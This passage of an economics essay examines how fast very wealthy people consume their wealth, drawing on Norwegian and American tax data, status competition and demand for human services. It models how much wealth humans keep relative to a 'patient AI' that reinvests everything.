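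The data are much weaker for the very wealthy. The gross saving rate drops for the richest 0.1%, who own a lot of private companies. The tax office values these companies from their accounts, which leave out goodwill, so the data miss most of the gains on them.

### Why the owners kept their gains

Fagereng and colleagues think that owners kept their gains because asset prices rose but the income from those assets didn't. Suppose a woman owns shares worth $600,000 that pay her $30,000 a year, a 5% return. Interest rates fall, investors accept a 3% return, and her shares rise to $1 million. She looks much richer, but her shares still pay $30,000 a year, and if she sold them and reinvested the $1 million at 3%, she would earn the same amount. She has no extra income to spend, so she keeps the shares and spends no more than before.

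If an investor's shares rise to $1 million because they now pay $50,000 a year, she can afford to consume more for the rest of her life. With γ at 2 and a return of 5%, the standard saver consumes 3% of her wealth, so she would raise her consumption from $18,000 to $30,000. Her full income also rises, and she still saves the same share of it. But she would save a smaller share of the money she receives than a poorer neighbour does, and might even sell some shares.

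The two explanations predict different saving by households whose income includes large capital gains. For every extra 10 percentage points of full income that came as gains, net saving should have fallen by 10 points if higher payouts caused the gains, or by about 0.7 points if falling returns did. It fell by 0.9 points.

Norway's markets mostly fit this account. Between 2005 and 2021 the short-term interest rate fell from 2.2% to 0.5%, while house prices rose by 53% relative to rents. Share prices rose by only 18% relative to dividends, but most Norwegians own far more housing than shares.

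Other explanations are possible. Owners may not follow prices, may find it costly to sell, or may not think of capital gains as income. A 2019 version of the study said that its findings challenged the standard models of saving. By 2021, the study had concluded from the same data that a standard model fits if returns fell.

AI that can do human work would raise the income that capital produces, and the model predicts that owners would consume part of their gains in that case. The 50% gross saving rate of rich Norwegians therefore doesn't imply that they would save nearly everything if returns rose.

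### American estimates

Trammell and Patel assume that the rich will probably keep saving more than the poor, and cite two American studies, by Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004) and by Saez and Zucman (2016). Fagereng and colleagues point out that these studies use different methods from their own.

Saez and Zucman calculated "synthetic" saving rates by following a group, such as the richest 1%, instead of individual people. If the group's wealth grows from 100 to 112 in a year and rising asset prices account for 6 of the increase, the other 6 must be saving. If rising asset prices account for 9, saving is only 3. Smith, Zidar and Zwick (2020) used different estimates of capital gains and found a considerably smaller gap between the saving rates of the rich and everyone else. Changes in the group's membership also affect the results. When a founder joins the top 1% because her company has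 grown in value, her fortune is added to the group's wealth, which can look like saving by the people who were already in it.

Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, and later Ludwig Straub (2018), compared people by permanent income, the part of their earnings they can expect to last. Economists can't observe it directly, so they have to estimate it. It differs from wealth, since a young surgeon may earn a lot and own little. In Norway, net saving doesn't rise with wealth, but it rises strongly with income, partly because people save much of what they earn in an unusually good year. So the American and Norwegian findings may conflict less than they seem.

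In Straub's model, the rich save a larger share because of their preferences. A version with capital gains can still reproduce the steep rise in gross saving seen in Norway, with no systematic rise in net saving. It fits Norway's flat net saving rate less closely, but well enough that we can't use the Norwegian data to rule out a taste for wealth like the one in Carroll's model.

Bach, Calvet and Sodini measured saving as a share of wealth instead of income. Within the richest tenth of people, total saving is roughly proportional to wealth, so the very rich and the moderately rich get richer at about the same rate. But individuals vary widely, so a person's wealth is a poor guide to how much she will save in a given year. The standard deviation of net saving was close to 60% of wealth a year, though this includes people with so little wealth that small sums produce huge rates.

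### What billionaires can be consuming

We can at least estimate how much the richest Americans could be consuming. Balkir, Saez and colleagues matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. They treated this group's consumption as zero because they consider it negligible next to the growth in the group's wealth, and they say that saving rates at the top "tend towards 100%". That assumption is reasonable in a study of taxes, but citing their figures as evidence that billionaires consume almost nothing would be circular.

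Their income data are more useful, because a billionaire usually needs cash to consume, and most ways of getting it show up on a tax return as dividends, interest, wages or gains on shares she sells. The average household in the top 400 reported $189 million of income a year and paid about $50 million of it in income tax, which left $139 million, or 1.7% of its wealth.

| Group, 2018–2020 | Average wealth | Reported income after income tax | As a share of wealth |
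|---|---|---|---|
| Next 300 | $3.8 billion | $93 million | 2.5% |
| Top 100 | $20.8 billion | $276 million | 1.3% |
| All 400 | $8.0 billion | $139 million | 1.7% |

These figures are rough upper bounds on m. Actual consumption is probably well below them, because people who sell shares often reinvest the money, and some of it goes to charity.

But owners of private businesses could consume more than the ceiling. A company can pay for its owner's flights. Tax rules also let some firms report losses while their accounts show profits, so an owner may take out cash that never appears as taxable income. The private businesses of the top 400 earned profits of 2.8% of their owners' wealth, so the gap between profits and taxable income could be large.

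Borrowing could be another gap. According to the popular "buy, borrow, die" theory, the rich never sell their shares and live on loans instead. Fox and Liscow tested this for the richest 1% of Americans. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Role of Unrealized Gains and Borrowing in the Taxation of the Rich* (2025) reports that their new borrowing each year is only 1–2% of their economic income, which includes gains on unsold assets. They also consume less than their liquid income, so most don't need loans to cover their spending. Fox and Liscow suggest "buy, save, die" as a better description.

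For a few of the very richest, reported income is even smaller. Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Warren Buffett together gained $130 billion between 2014 and 2018. Fox and Liscow (2024), in *Why Don't the Rich Pay More Taxes?*, calculate that they reported less than 4% of their economic income, or at most about $5 billion in total.

### The AI boom in California

With the recent rise in technology shares, some owners' wealth grew about as fast as it might in an automated economy. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) reports that the wealth of the state's billionaires grew by 37% in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 31% in 2025. The wealth of all American billionaires grew more slowly, by between 20% and 28% a year over the same period (Saez and Zucman, 2026).

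Boll and colleagues examined Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, whose wealth is almost all in shares of Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia. Between 2019 and 2025 the four gained $723 billion. They realised only $11.8 billion in taxable gains by selling shares, and received $2.3 billion in pay. Page and Brin sold no Alphabet shares in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and took a salary of $1 a year.

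Their companies' low payouts suggest that dividends added roughly $4 billion. After income tax of about 30%, the four men had some $13 billion left, and they could have borrowed up to $3.1 billion against shares they had pledged. The total is $16 billion over seven years, or 0.6% of their average wealth a year. They could have consumed more by drawing on their other assets, which were worth $26 billion, or 3% of their wealth, at the end of 2025.

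The Norwegian explanation doesn't fit these fortunes well. Boll and colleagues attribute their rise to investors' expectations of higher future profits, so the owners should have consumed part of their gains before those profits arrived. Even if they expected to earn only 5% from then on, savers with γ = 2 would have consumed 3% of their wealth a year, or about $12 billion among the four of them. At an expected return of 30%, they would have consumed about $60 billion. They took far less cash from their companies than either amount.

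Other Californian billionaires seem to have behaved similarly. They paid an estimated $3.2 billion a year in state income tax in 2023–2025, barely more than the average of about $3 billion since 2019, although their wealth more than doubled during the boom. This suggests they took little extra income. The tax evidence is weaker than the share records because Boll and colleagues had to estimate the tax from statistics on high earners.

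These men behaved as if m falls when wealth jumps, but three years is a short time to change how one lives. A founder may also doubt that the boom will last, and so be careful not to raise his spending in line with a share price that could halve. We don't know what these men would do after twenty years of such returns.

### Gifts, taxes and inheritance

Billionaires give away and pay in taxes at least as much as they are likely to consume. Balkir and colleagues estimate that the top 400 give 0.6% of their wealth to charity each year and pay 1.3% in taxes, including taxes on the companies they own. The four Californians gave away shares worth $17.4 billion over seven years, a similar fraction of their wealth. Boll and colleagues think this giving "likely dwarfs" what the four consumed, but they are inferring this without data on consumption.

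These payments reduce human wealth only if the recipients consume the money. Taxes could become large. The top 400 paid about a fifth of their income in taxes over 2010–2019, counting gains on unsold shares as income. At a return of 30%, that would be 6% of their wealth every year. If governments spent it all on pensions and hospitals, humans would fall behind a patient AI quite quickly, even if the billionaires consumed very little.

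Taxes don't automatically rise as fast as wealth. During the boom, California's billionaires paid about 1.1% of their wealth a year, down from 1.4% in 2019–2022, because little of their gain counted as income. Researchers disagree about how much the very rich pay. Balkir and colleagues put the tax rate of the top 400 at 24% of economic income. The Cato Institute, a think tank, gives a range of 38% to 73%, with the highest figure including gifts to charity.

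Trammell suggested that large fortunes may also shrink after their owners die, because heirs squander them. American tax records don't track the heirs, but they show that fortunes lose little when their owners die. About 1% of the 400 richest Americans died each year between 2010 and 2019. The government collected 0.8% of the fortune in estate tax if the owner was married and 7% if the owner was single. For single owners, gifts to charity and other deductions came to about another fifth of the fortune. Averaged over all 400 fortunes, estate and gift taxes came to less than 0.05% of wealth a year.

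Rich families can seem to decline without consuming lavishly, because their wealth is divided among more heirs. If a woman with $8 billion has three children and each of them has three, her grandchildren would inherit about $900 million each if nobody consumed or earned anything. None of them would be a billionaire, but the family's total wealth would be unchanged. To judge whether heirs consume too much, we would need to add up what all the descendants own and separate their consumption from gifts, taxes and investment losses.

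How fast the very wealthy consume could greatly affect how much wealth they keep. After thirty years, someone who consumes 1.7% of their wealth a year has 60% of what they would have had if they had consumed nothing, while someone who consumes 5% a year has 22%.

### How far today's rich are a guide

The Forbes list overrepresents people who held on to their wealth, since a founder who sold her company early and spent much of the money isn't on it. This bias is stronger in Balkir and colleagues' figures for full income, because they take the richest people of 2019 and count their gains over the previous ten years. If AI made ordinary families very rich, they might behave more like the top 1% of Norwegians than like the people on the Forbes list.

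This selection is less of a problem when predicting what happens to human wealth as a whole. If the most persistent savers end up owning most of it, as Trammell and Patel expect, their habits will matter more than the average person's.

Many of the richest people also have reason to keep their shares, which give them control of companies they built. Selling enough to pay for a vastly more expensive life could mean losing that control. Founders might care less about control and be more willing to sell if AI systems ran most companies, but they might care more if owning AI companies became the main source of power.

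Tax law discourages selling too. Suppose a founder paid almost nothing for her shares and would owe a third of any gain in tax. She has to sell $1.5 million of shares to consume $1 million. If she keeps them until she dies, American law treats her heirs as if they had bought the shares at their price when she died, so nobody ever pays income tax on her gain. Liscow and Fox argue in *The Rich’s Real Tax Trick Isn’t ‘Buy, Borrow, Die’* that the rich avoid tax mainly by holding assets this way. Taxing gains every year would remove this reason to hold, and owners might then consume more.

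Finally, today's billionaires live in a world where almost everyone else is much poorer. They hire pilots, cooks and doctors at wages that people accept because they need the money, and most of what they buy is designed for far less wealthy customers. A household with $139 million a year can buy nearly anything on sale. If millions of people were that rich, human help might cost much more, and firms would have good reason to invent products worth $100 million. Both changes could raise m above today's level.

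### From today's figures to m

If returns were much higher, someone who now consumes 1.7% of her wealth a year might keep consuming the same amount of money, the same fraction of her wealth, or the same share of her income. If billionaires earn 10% a year on their wealth, including gains on unsold shares, 1.7% of wealth is 17% of income. At a return of 30%, 17% of income would be 5.1% of wealth.

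The table applies each response until the AI's wealth has grown a millionfold, which takes about 46 years. It assumes that billionaires consume the full 1.7%, which is a ceiling.

| What stays the same when the return rises to 30% | Wealth consumed each year (m) | Wealth retained | AI share, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaires' consumption in dollars | 1.7%, then falling | 94% | 1.1% |
| Billionaires' consumption as a fraction of wealth | 1.7% | 46% | 2.2% |
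| Billionaires' consumption as a share of income | 5.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Rich Norwegians' consumption as a share of income | 15% | 0.1% | 91% |

Under the standard formula, billionaires who consume 1.7% of their wealth at a return of 5–10% have a γ of about 1.1 to 1.2, well below the central guess of 2. If their γ stayed the same, they would consume 3–6% of their wealth at a return of 30%, close to the figure in the third row.

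The first two rows become more likely if m falls as people get richer. It does fall across the groups of billionaires. The ceiling drops from 2.5% for households with $3.8 billion to 0.6% for the four Californians, whose wealth averaged about $96 billion each. As wealth rises 25-fold, the ceiling falls by a factor of about four, close to the factor of five in Carroll's square-root example.

This comparison probably exaggerates how much any one person's m would fall. The four Californians are so rich partly because they kept shares that paid almost no dividends, and those low payouts also lower the ceiling. A safer assumption is that people like today's billionaires would consume between 1% and 5% of their wealth a year at a return of 30%, with the lower half of that range more likely if the behaviour seen in California lasts. For other rich people, 15% is still the better guess.

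## Status and goods in fixed supply

People's wants might keep growing with their wealth because new goods appear, and also because people want to rank above others. A list of the hundred richest people has a hundred places however rich the world becomes, so anyone who joins it displaces someone else. Keynes thought that the desire for higher rank might be insatiable, and no amount of production can satisfy it for everyone, because people can't all be above average.

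In 1899 Thorstein Veblen called spending for status "conspicuous consumption". In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" for goods that people value for how they rank against others, and for goods whose supply can't grow, such as a particular beach or an original painting.

People can compete for status without using up much of their wealth, for example by bidding for old paintings or accumulating shares, whereas competing by building yachts uses up a lot of it.

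### How much people care about rank

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that people care less about how much they have than about how they compare with others. His first flight, at about age ten, gave him some status because many of his friends in small-town Wisconsin had never flown. Today anyone can open Instagram and see strangers on private jets. He thinks technology has made nearly everyone richer, but people feel worse off because they compare themselves with so many more people. He expects this to continue even if machines meet every material need.

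Thompson relies on everyday observation, but researchers have tried to measure the same thing. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In the first, you have twice as much as other people. In the second, you have twice as much as in the first, but less than everyone else. Harvard Magazine reports that when the question was about income, 48% chose the first world, which means they would give up half their income to stay ahead of others.

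Rank may matter more to people who are already well off. In another survey with the same kind of question, quoted on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, a third of respondents preferred earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. When all the sums were four times as large, 48% chose to earn more than others. Rank also matters more for some goods than for others. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007), a Swedish survey cited in the Overcoming Bias post *Mea Culpa*, found that people cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, and less about how their leisure or car safety did. This points to higher consumption, since a better car uses more resources than a free afternoon.

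These choices had no consequences for the respondents. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers construct the survey and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show that they care about real income.

In a randomised trial, van Rooij, Coibion and colleagues (2024, *Keeping Up with the Jansens*) told some Dutch households the average income or debt of people like them, which changed what they believed about their peers. Believing they earned more than their peers made people much happier, but the effects on spending over the following months were small. People can therefore care a lot about their rank without spending much to improve it, at least in the short run.

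### The same outlay in four uses

Suppose that humans own 99 units of productive wealth and a patient AI owns 1, that both earn the same return, and that humans spend 5% of their wealth every year on competing with each other. After 20 years, the result depends on what they bought:

| What humans compete for | Where the money goes | Wealth retained | AI share, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaches and originals that other humans own | To human sellers, who reinvest it | 100% | 1.0% |
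| Ever larger yachts | Into steel, fuel and robot time | 37% | 2.7% |
| Beaches and originals that AI owners rent out | To the AI, which reinvests it | 37% | 64% |
| The largest fortune | Into productive capital | 100% | 1.0% |

An economist who looked only at household budgets would see the same spending in the first three rows.

### Bidding for scarce things

A bidding war for a beach transfers money from the buyer to the seller, like the sale of a painting between humans described in the first section. If the seller reinvests the money, humanity loses only the time of the agents and lawyers. If sellers instead consumed half of what they received, the AI's share after 20 years would be 1.6%.

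Spending on things in fixed supply could become very large. Suppose a family spends 80 units a year on ordinary goods and 20 on renting land. Assume also that γ is 2 for the ordinary goods and that the family's enjoyment of its land doesn't depend on them. When its consumption of ordinary goods doubles, a further unit of them is worth a quarter as much, so the family will pay four times as much for the same land. If every family's total spending rises a hundredfold and the amount of land stays the same, rent goes from 20% of the budget to 84%. Consumption of ordinary goods rises only about twentyfold, so judging its growth by total spending would overestimate it by a factor of five.

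The calculation exaggerates for most land, since people can build towers or artificial islands when rents get high enough, and building them uses resources. It better fits a house on one particular bay.

If AI owners hold the scarce things, they collect this rising rent. The third row of the table is an extreme case because the AI's 1% share of total wealth doesn't include the value of what it rents out. An owner who could collect 5% of human wealth every year forever would eventually receive everything humans have. The right to those payments would be worth 99 units today, as much as all human wealth, so an AI with 1 unit couldn't buy it at a fair price.

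Humans who own all the land at the start are fairly safe. If they sell it for what the future rents are worth and reinvest the money, they lose nothing. They lose heavily if they sell before they understand how valuable it will become, or if they consume what they receive. An AI might also create new scarce things, such as membership of a club that admits only a thousand people. It would need almost no resources to do this, and people would have no earlier owner to buy from instead.

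### Races in display

Suppose two people with 100-metre yachts each order a 200-metre one. Their relative status stays the same, but building the new yachts uses up materials and robot time. If they had agreed to keep their old yachts, they would have had the same status and more wealth.

The economist Robert Frank calls effects like this positional externalities, because one person's purchase makes another's look worse. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, he argues that many of them not only hurt feelings but also impose large economic costs on people who can't easily avoid them. He proposes a tax similar to a charge on pollution. A tax on yachts would work well if owners compete over how much they pay. If tax makes up four fifths of the price, an owner who spends 5 units uses only 1 unit of resources, and the government receives the other 4. If owners compete over length, the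 tax helps only by making them order shorter yachts.

*The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011) provides the best evidence that purchases spread from neighbour to neighbour. It uses data from the Dutch Postcode Lottery, which picks a postal code at random each week and gives cash and a new BMW to the participants who live there. Since the draw is random, similarity to the winners or rising wealth on the street can't alone explain why neighbours bought cars.

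Most winners got rid of their BMWs, and the extra money went largely into cars and other durable goods. According to a working-paper version that the economist Chris Blattman quotes on his blog, a family was close to 7 percentage points more likely to buy a car in the six months after the household next door won. Its main car was also half a year newer on average, a difference of about 7%.

Envy is only one possible reason the winners' neighbours bought cars. A reader of Blattman's post wondered whether they had simply bought the winners' unwanted BMWs at a good price, which would be a transfer that left no one worse off. People also learn about cars from each other. *Interpersonal Effects in Consumption*, a study of all residents of two Finnish provinces, finds that people's car purchases strongly follow those of their nearest neighbours, but that most of the evidence points to shared information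 rather than envy. Shemesh, in *Heterogenous Peer Effects*, reaches a different conclusion for Southern California. Neighbours' influence there is strongest in suburbs where they are likely to know each other well, especially for expensive cars. A neighbour's purchase also affects sales of other makes, which a recommendation for one particular car wouldn't explain.

People also seem to follow the spending of those richer than they are. Bertrand and Morse (2016), in *Trickle-Down Consumption*, find that non-rich American households consume a larger share of their income when the rich around them earn and consume more. Higher local prices or expectations of higher future income can't fully explain this. The households also shift their budgets towards goods that other people can see, as they would if they were trying to maintain their status.

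If AI made the owners of capital far richer, the same behaviour would lead other people to save less. This would have little direct effect on humanity's total wealth if those people owned little of it. The effect would be larger if people with a hundred million tried to live like people with a hundred billion, but neither the lottery nor the American data provide much evidence about people that rich.

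Thompson thinks that cheap goods will stop impressing people, and that people will compete for status through unique things, especially those made by other humans. A yacht that anyone can order from a robot shipyard wouldn't impress many people. If he is right, more of the competition would be over originals, which use up few resources. But a yacht that only a trillionaire can afford would still impress people, and it would use up a lot of resources.

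### Competing in wealth itself

People who compete to own the most have to save. Households in Maresca's model, for example, compete for a larger share of AI labour by saving about 80% of output before AI arrives. They want that share for the income rather than for admiration.

In the model, each household's share of AI labour is proportional to its wealth raised to the power λ (lambda). At λ = 0 every household gets the same amount. At λ = 1 a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more, and at λ = 2 it gets 21% more. Maresca takes the probability that AI arrives in any given year from two sets of forecasts, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. Interest rates in the first year are:

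| λ | Cotra's forecasts | Metaculus forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 17.7% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 18.5% |

Most of the rise comes between λ = 0 and λ = 1, so the race can happen even if the richest don't take everything.

These interest rates are much higher than what capital earns by producing things. Someone who lends money gives up the claim on AI labour that owning capital would bring, so borrowers have to compensate her. Capital also earns less over time as everyone builds more of it. Households' wealth therefore grows more slowly than one would expect from the interest rates.

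No household gains on the others, so Maresca describes the race as a form of prisoner's dilemma in which every household would have been happier if they had all agreed to save less.

One objection is that households' saving would be useful, because it would pay for data centres and other infrastructure and so bring AI and its benefits sooner. The model can't capture this because it takes the chances of AI arriving as given, although Maresca acknowledges that they probably depend on investment. It also holds the total supply of AI labour constant, so saving can't increase it. In reality people could build more machines, and a household could gain AI labour without taking it from another. The objection is a good reason to doubt that households would be better off saving less, though faster arrival is an advantage only if the AI is safe.

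Either way, the race helps humans keep up with a patient AI, which was already saving everything. If the race leads them to consume 1% of their wealth a year instead of 5%, then after five years they have 22% more wealth than they otherwise would.

In the model, though, the race ends when AI arrives, because the shares of AI labour never change after that. Households then have no strategic reason to save, just when returns become very high. The race would continue only if relative wealth kept bringing people something they want, such as control over companies or a high place on the Forbes list.

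If it did, it would strengthen the case for a lasting taste for wealth. Competition would also give a reason for Carroll's α = 1, his assumption about how fast people tire of wealth. Suppose people care about their wealth divided by the average. If everyone's wealth doubles, their positions stay the same, but an extra unit of wealth now raises a person's position half as much as before. That unit is therefore worth half as much to her, which is what α = 1 means. If γ is 2, Carroll's square-root rule then applies, and people who start by consuming 5% of their wealth retain the 69% calculated earlier.

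### When status seeking raises m

Spending on display raises m most among people who already have everything else they want. Suppose a woman owns 100 units, earns 30% a year and spends a fixed 5 a year. Without rivals, she keeps about 83% of the wealth she would have if she spent nothing, however long growth lasts. If she also spends 1% of her wealth each year on outdoing her neighbours, she has 68% after 20 years and 30% after a century. The fraction keeps falling because her rivals also get richer, so the cost of staying ahead of them grows with her wealth.

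For someone who is far from satiation, caring about other people's consumption can instead reduce the share of wealth she consumes. The standard saver with γ = 2 consumes 15.5% of her wealth a year at a return of 30%. If she cares only about how her consumption compares with the average, then when everyone's consumption doubles, a further unit is worth half as much to her instead of a quarter. She therefore saves as if γ were 1 and consumes only 1% of her wealth a year. If she compares herself with others only half as strongly, she consumes about 11%, the same as with the habits described earlier.

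She can behave like this only if she foresees how much her neighbours will consume in twenty years and saves to keep up with them. The evidence suggests people mostly react to what others have already bought. The lottery winners' neighbours replaced their cars within months, and the households Bertrand and Morse studied saved less as the gap between them and the rich widened. It is safer to assume that display raises m, but only slightly, because van Rooij and colleagues found small effects on spending.

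Whether people compete through display or through saving also depends on what others can see. Neighbours notice a yacht but not a share portfolio, which favours display. The very richest are an exception, because Forbes ranks them by estimated wealth. They can rise in the ranking without buying anything, and consumption reduces the wealth on which they are ranked.

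## Services that people want from other people

Other people's time is also in fixed supply, and people want it for more than status. If they still prefer a human teacher, nurse or violinist when a machine could do the job, they will have to outbid each other for a limited number of hours. Human services could then take up most of what people spend, which would look like an enormous rise in consumption. But this spending transfers wealth to the teachers, nurses and violinists, so how much of it humanity uses up depends on what they do with the money.

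### Baumol's cost disease

A string quartet takes four players the same time to perform today as it did two centuries ago. The economist William Baumol used this example to explain why live music gets more expensive while manufactured goods get cheaper. As factories become more productive, they can pay their workers more, and orchestras have to raise pay too or lose players to other jobs. But the musicians play no more concerts than before, so ticket prices rise relative to the price of a shirt. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In an automated economy there may be no factory wages to match, but ticket prices would still rise because richer audiences would compete for the same number of performances.

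Whether people end up spending more of their money on services depends on how readily they switch to machine goods. Take a household that spends 80 on machine goods and 20 on human services, and let machine goods become 100 times cheaper relative to services. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures the switching. At σ = 0.5, a 1% fall in the relative price of machine goods makes people buy about 0.5% more of them relative to services. If σ is the same at all prices, then after the change

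spending on services / spending on machine goods = (20 / 80) × 100^(1 − σ).

| σ | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.2% |

Human services come to take up most of people's spending if people hardly accept machine goods as a replacement for them (σ below 1), and almost none of it if people accept machine goods fairly readily (σ above 1).

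The formula leaves out the effect of getting richer, which may be larger. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today, although Americans eat more. Imas's *What will be scarce?* cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Once people can afford all the food they want, they spend extra income on other things, and in the past much of it went to services.

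### The case for a relational sector

Imas expects this to continue after automation. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human providing them. He opens with the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. Similarly, machines might take over a doctor's paperwork while she still explains the diagnosis and comforts the patient.

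To test whether people value human involvement itself, Imas and his colleagues had people bid real money for art prints. They told bidders that either a human or an AI had made the print, and that it was either the only copy or one of 500. People paid more for a human-made print, but the premium shrank when there were many copies. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. In his interview with Patel, however, Imas said that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, so the effect there may be weak. He thinks people see a single print as a connection with the artist, and anything an AI makes as something it could make again.

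People were therefore paying partly for exclusivity. In another experiment, by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others couldn't have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. Imas concludes that such wants are hard to satisfy fully, much as Keynes did about relative needs.

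Other experiments give less support to a lasting premium for human work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read a story and told some of them that an AI had written it. Those readers found the story less authentic and evocative than the others did, but were willing to give up just as much of their study payment to read the ending, even though 40% of participants said they would pay less for AI-written work, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025). Columbia Business School describes a study in which people valued art labeled "human-made" more highly only when they saw it next to art labeled as AI-made. The premium may therefore be small where shoppers rarely see the two side by side.

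None of these experiments involved nursing or teaching, where human presence probably matters more than it does for a print. Imas also points out that American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much overall as those in the bottom fifth, but the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He admits that economists lack the data to predict how large the relational sector will be. They would need to ask people what they would pay for each of many services with and without the human part.

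### Why the human share might stay small

Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, begins with an example that favours Imas. Let K be the machine goods a person consumes and L the human services, and let her satisfaction be

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

A consumer who can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine goods but at most 1 from human services cares only mildly about having humans around. But if she always has one unit of human services, their share of her spending rises from 9% when her quantity of machine goods, K, is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10, because each additional machine good becomes worth almost nothing to her.

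Trammell nevertheless expects the share of spending that goes to services from people to end up small, mainly because new machine-made goods will keep appearing, as they have in the past. He compares human services to Coca-Cola, whose original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today. The company could limit supply and many people loved the taste, but other firms kept inventing drinks that some customers liked better.

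He also argues that human services take up the customer's time. Most people wouldn't go back to riding a slow, bumpy horse even if the ride were free. If an evening of machine entertainment becomes much better than an evening at a concert, people may skip the concert even when the ticket costs nothing. Appetite is limited too, so every meal a human cooks replaces one that a machine might cook better.

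Trammell and Imas disagree partly because they have different services in mind. Trammell notes that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in the sector less than 0.6%. Imas thinks performers are the wrong example and counts care, education, hospitality and therapy, which together with similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But many of those jobs exist because machines can't yet do them, so we can't infer from their number how many people would pay extra for a human. Today's rich may also be a poor guide to how people would spend if AI made goods abundant. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell points out that someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how a modern American spends $40,000.

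### Whether labour's share falls to zero

In the standard models of automation, including those by Aghion and colleagues (2019) and Nordhaus (2021), labour's share of income, the part of total income that people earn by working, falls towards zero once automation goes far enough. Trammell thinks this outcome is probably right, but that the models understate the chance of the share holding up. They treat everything the economy makes as a single good that people can either consume or turn into capital, so they can't represent a world with ever more robots and a fixed number of ballerinas.

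Albrecht (*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, 2026) replies to Trammell and Patel that a share of zero requires one of two extreme conditions. Either machines replace people perfectly in every task, or capital grows without limit until its income far exceeds what workers earn. For capital to keep growing, the next machine must always earn enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers require. Rapid progress makes this harder because new machines make old ones obsolete. If machines lose 30% of their value a year and savers require 3%, the next machine must earn at least 33% a year, however many machines already exist.

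Albrecht's argument is a good reason to doubt that labor's share would be exactly zero, but a weaker reason to expect a high one, since he accepts that capital's share could rise to 70% or 80%. Trammell and Patel make no claim about how long growth will last, and by "full automation" they mean only that every job has a machine-made alternative that buyers regard as a fairly close substitute. Obsolescence matters more for the returns in this estimate. If machines lose 30% of their value a year, they must earn 60% for their owners to get the 30% return used in most of the examples.

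### What a payment to a person uses up

Suppose Imas is right and people spend most of their money on each other's services. When a rich woman pays a violinist, the payment is a transfer, just as it is when she buys a painting from another person.

An evening of a violinist's time also counts as consumption today because she could have spent it on work that builds something. In a fully automated economy, her time would have little other productive use. Patel argues that firms would struggle to fit people into production organised around AI systems that think thousands of times faster. Trammell agrees that a person who did even a tenth of a job could make the whole job slower or worse.

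A restaurant meal, like a flight, is partly consumption. Only the waiter's pay is a transfer, and it too leads to consumption later, when he spends it on machine-made goods.

To see how much, suppose the violinist receives 100. She and everyone who later receives part of the money spend 30% of their share on machine goods and 60% on other people's services, and save 10%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that machine goods cost exactly as much as the resources they use up.

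| | Received | Spent on machine goods | Paid to other people | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist | 100 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Her teacher, masseur and cook | 60 | 18 | 36 | 6 |
| The people they pay | 36 | 10.8 | 21.6 | 3.6 |
| Everyone after that | 54 | 16.2 | 32.4 | 5.4 |
| Total | 250 | 75 | 150 | 25 |

National accountants would record 250 of spending on services and 75 on machine goods, or 325 in all. Human wealth would fall by only 75, because people save the other 25.

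How much wealth is preserved depends on how much people save compared with what they spend on machine goods. If they save nothing, the whole 100 is eventually spent on machine goods, however many violinists and cooks it passes through first. Paying a person instead of buying a yacht therefore preserves wealth only if that person, or someone who receives the money later, saves some of it. Paying ordinary workers has a modest effect. If a billionaire in an automated economy consumed 1.7% of her wealth a year and paid half of that amount to people who behaved as in the table, humanity would still lose about 1.5% of her wealth a year.

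The standard saver leads to a similar conclusion. Assume that γ is 2 for machine goods, that the return is 30%, and that people enjoy concerts just as much however many machine goods they have. By the rule that applied to land, people will pay four times as much for the same concert when their consumption of machine goods doubles. That consumption grows by 14.5% a year and concert prices by 29%, so concerts eventually take nearly the whole budget. Competition for tickets makes total spending soar, but people still buy machine goods worth 15.5% of their wealth each year, so m is the same as if there were no concerts.

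Human services can preserve a lot of wealth if people come to want them instead of more machine goods. For example, a group of people might own 100 units of wealth, want a fixed 5 units of machine goods a year, and spend ever larger sums trying to hire the best violinist. Their total spending might rise a thousandfold, but at a return of 30% they would still keep 83% of their potential wealth, as long as the violinists wanted no more than their share of the 5 units. So even if people never tire of exclusivity, as Imas claims, their desire for it would use up little of humanity's wealth if only other humans could satisfy it.

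Trammell's argument about time also works in reverse. Someone who spends an evening at a concert doesn't spend it flying a private jet. If people remain more interested in each other than in machines, they will have less time to use up resources.

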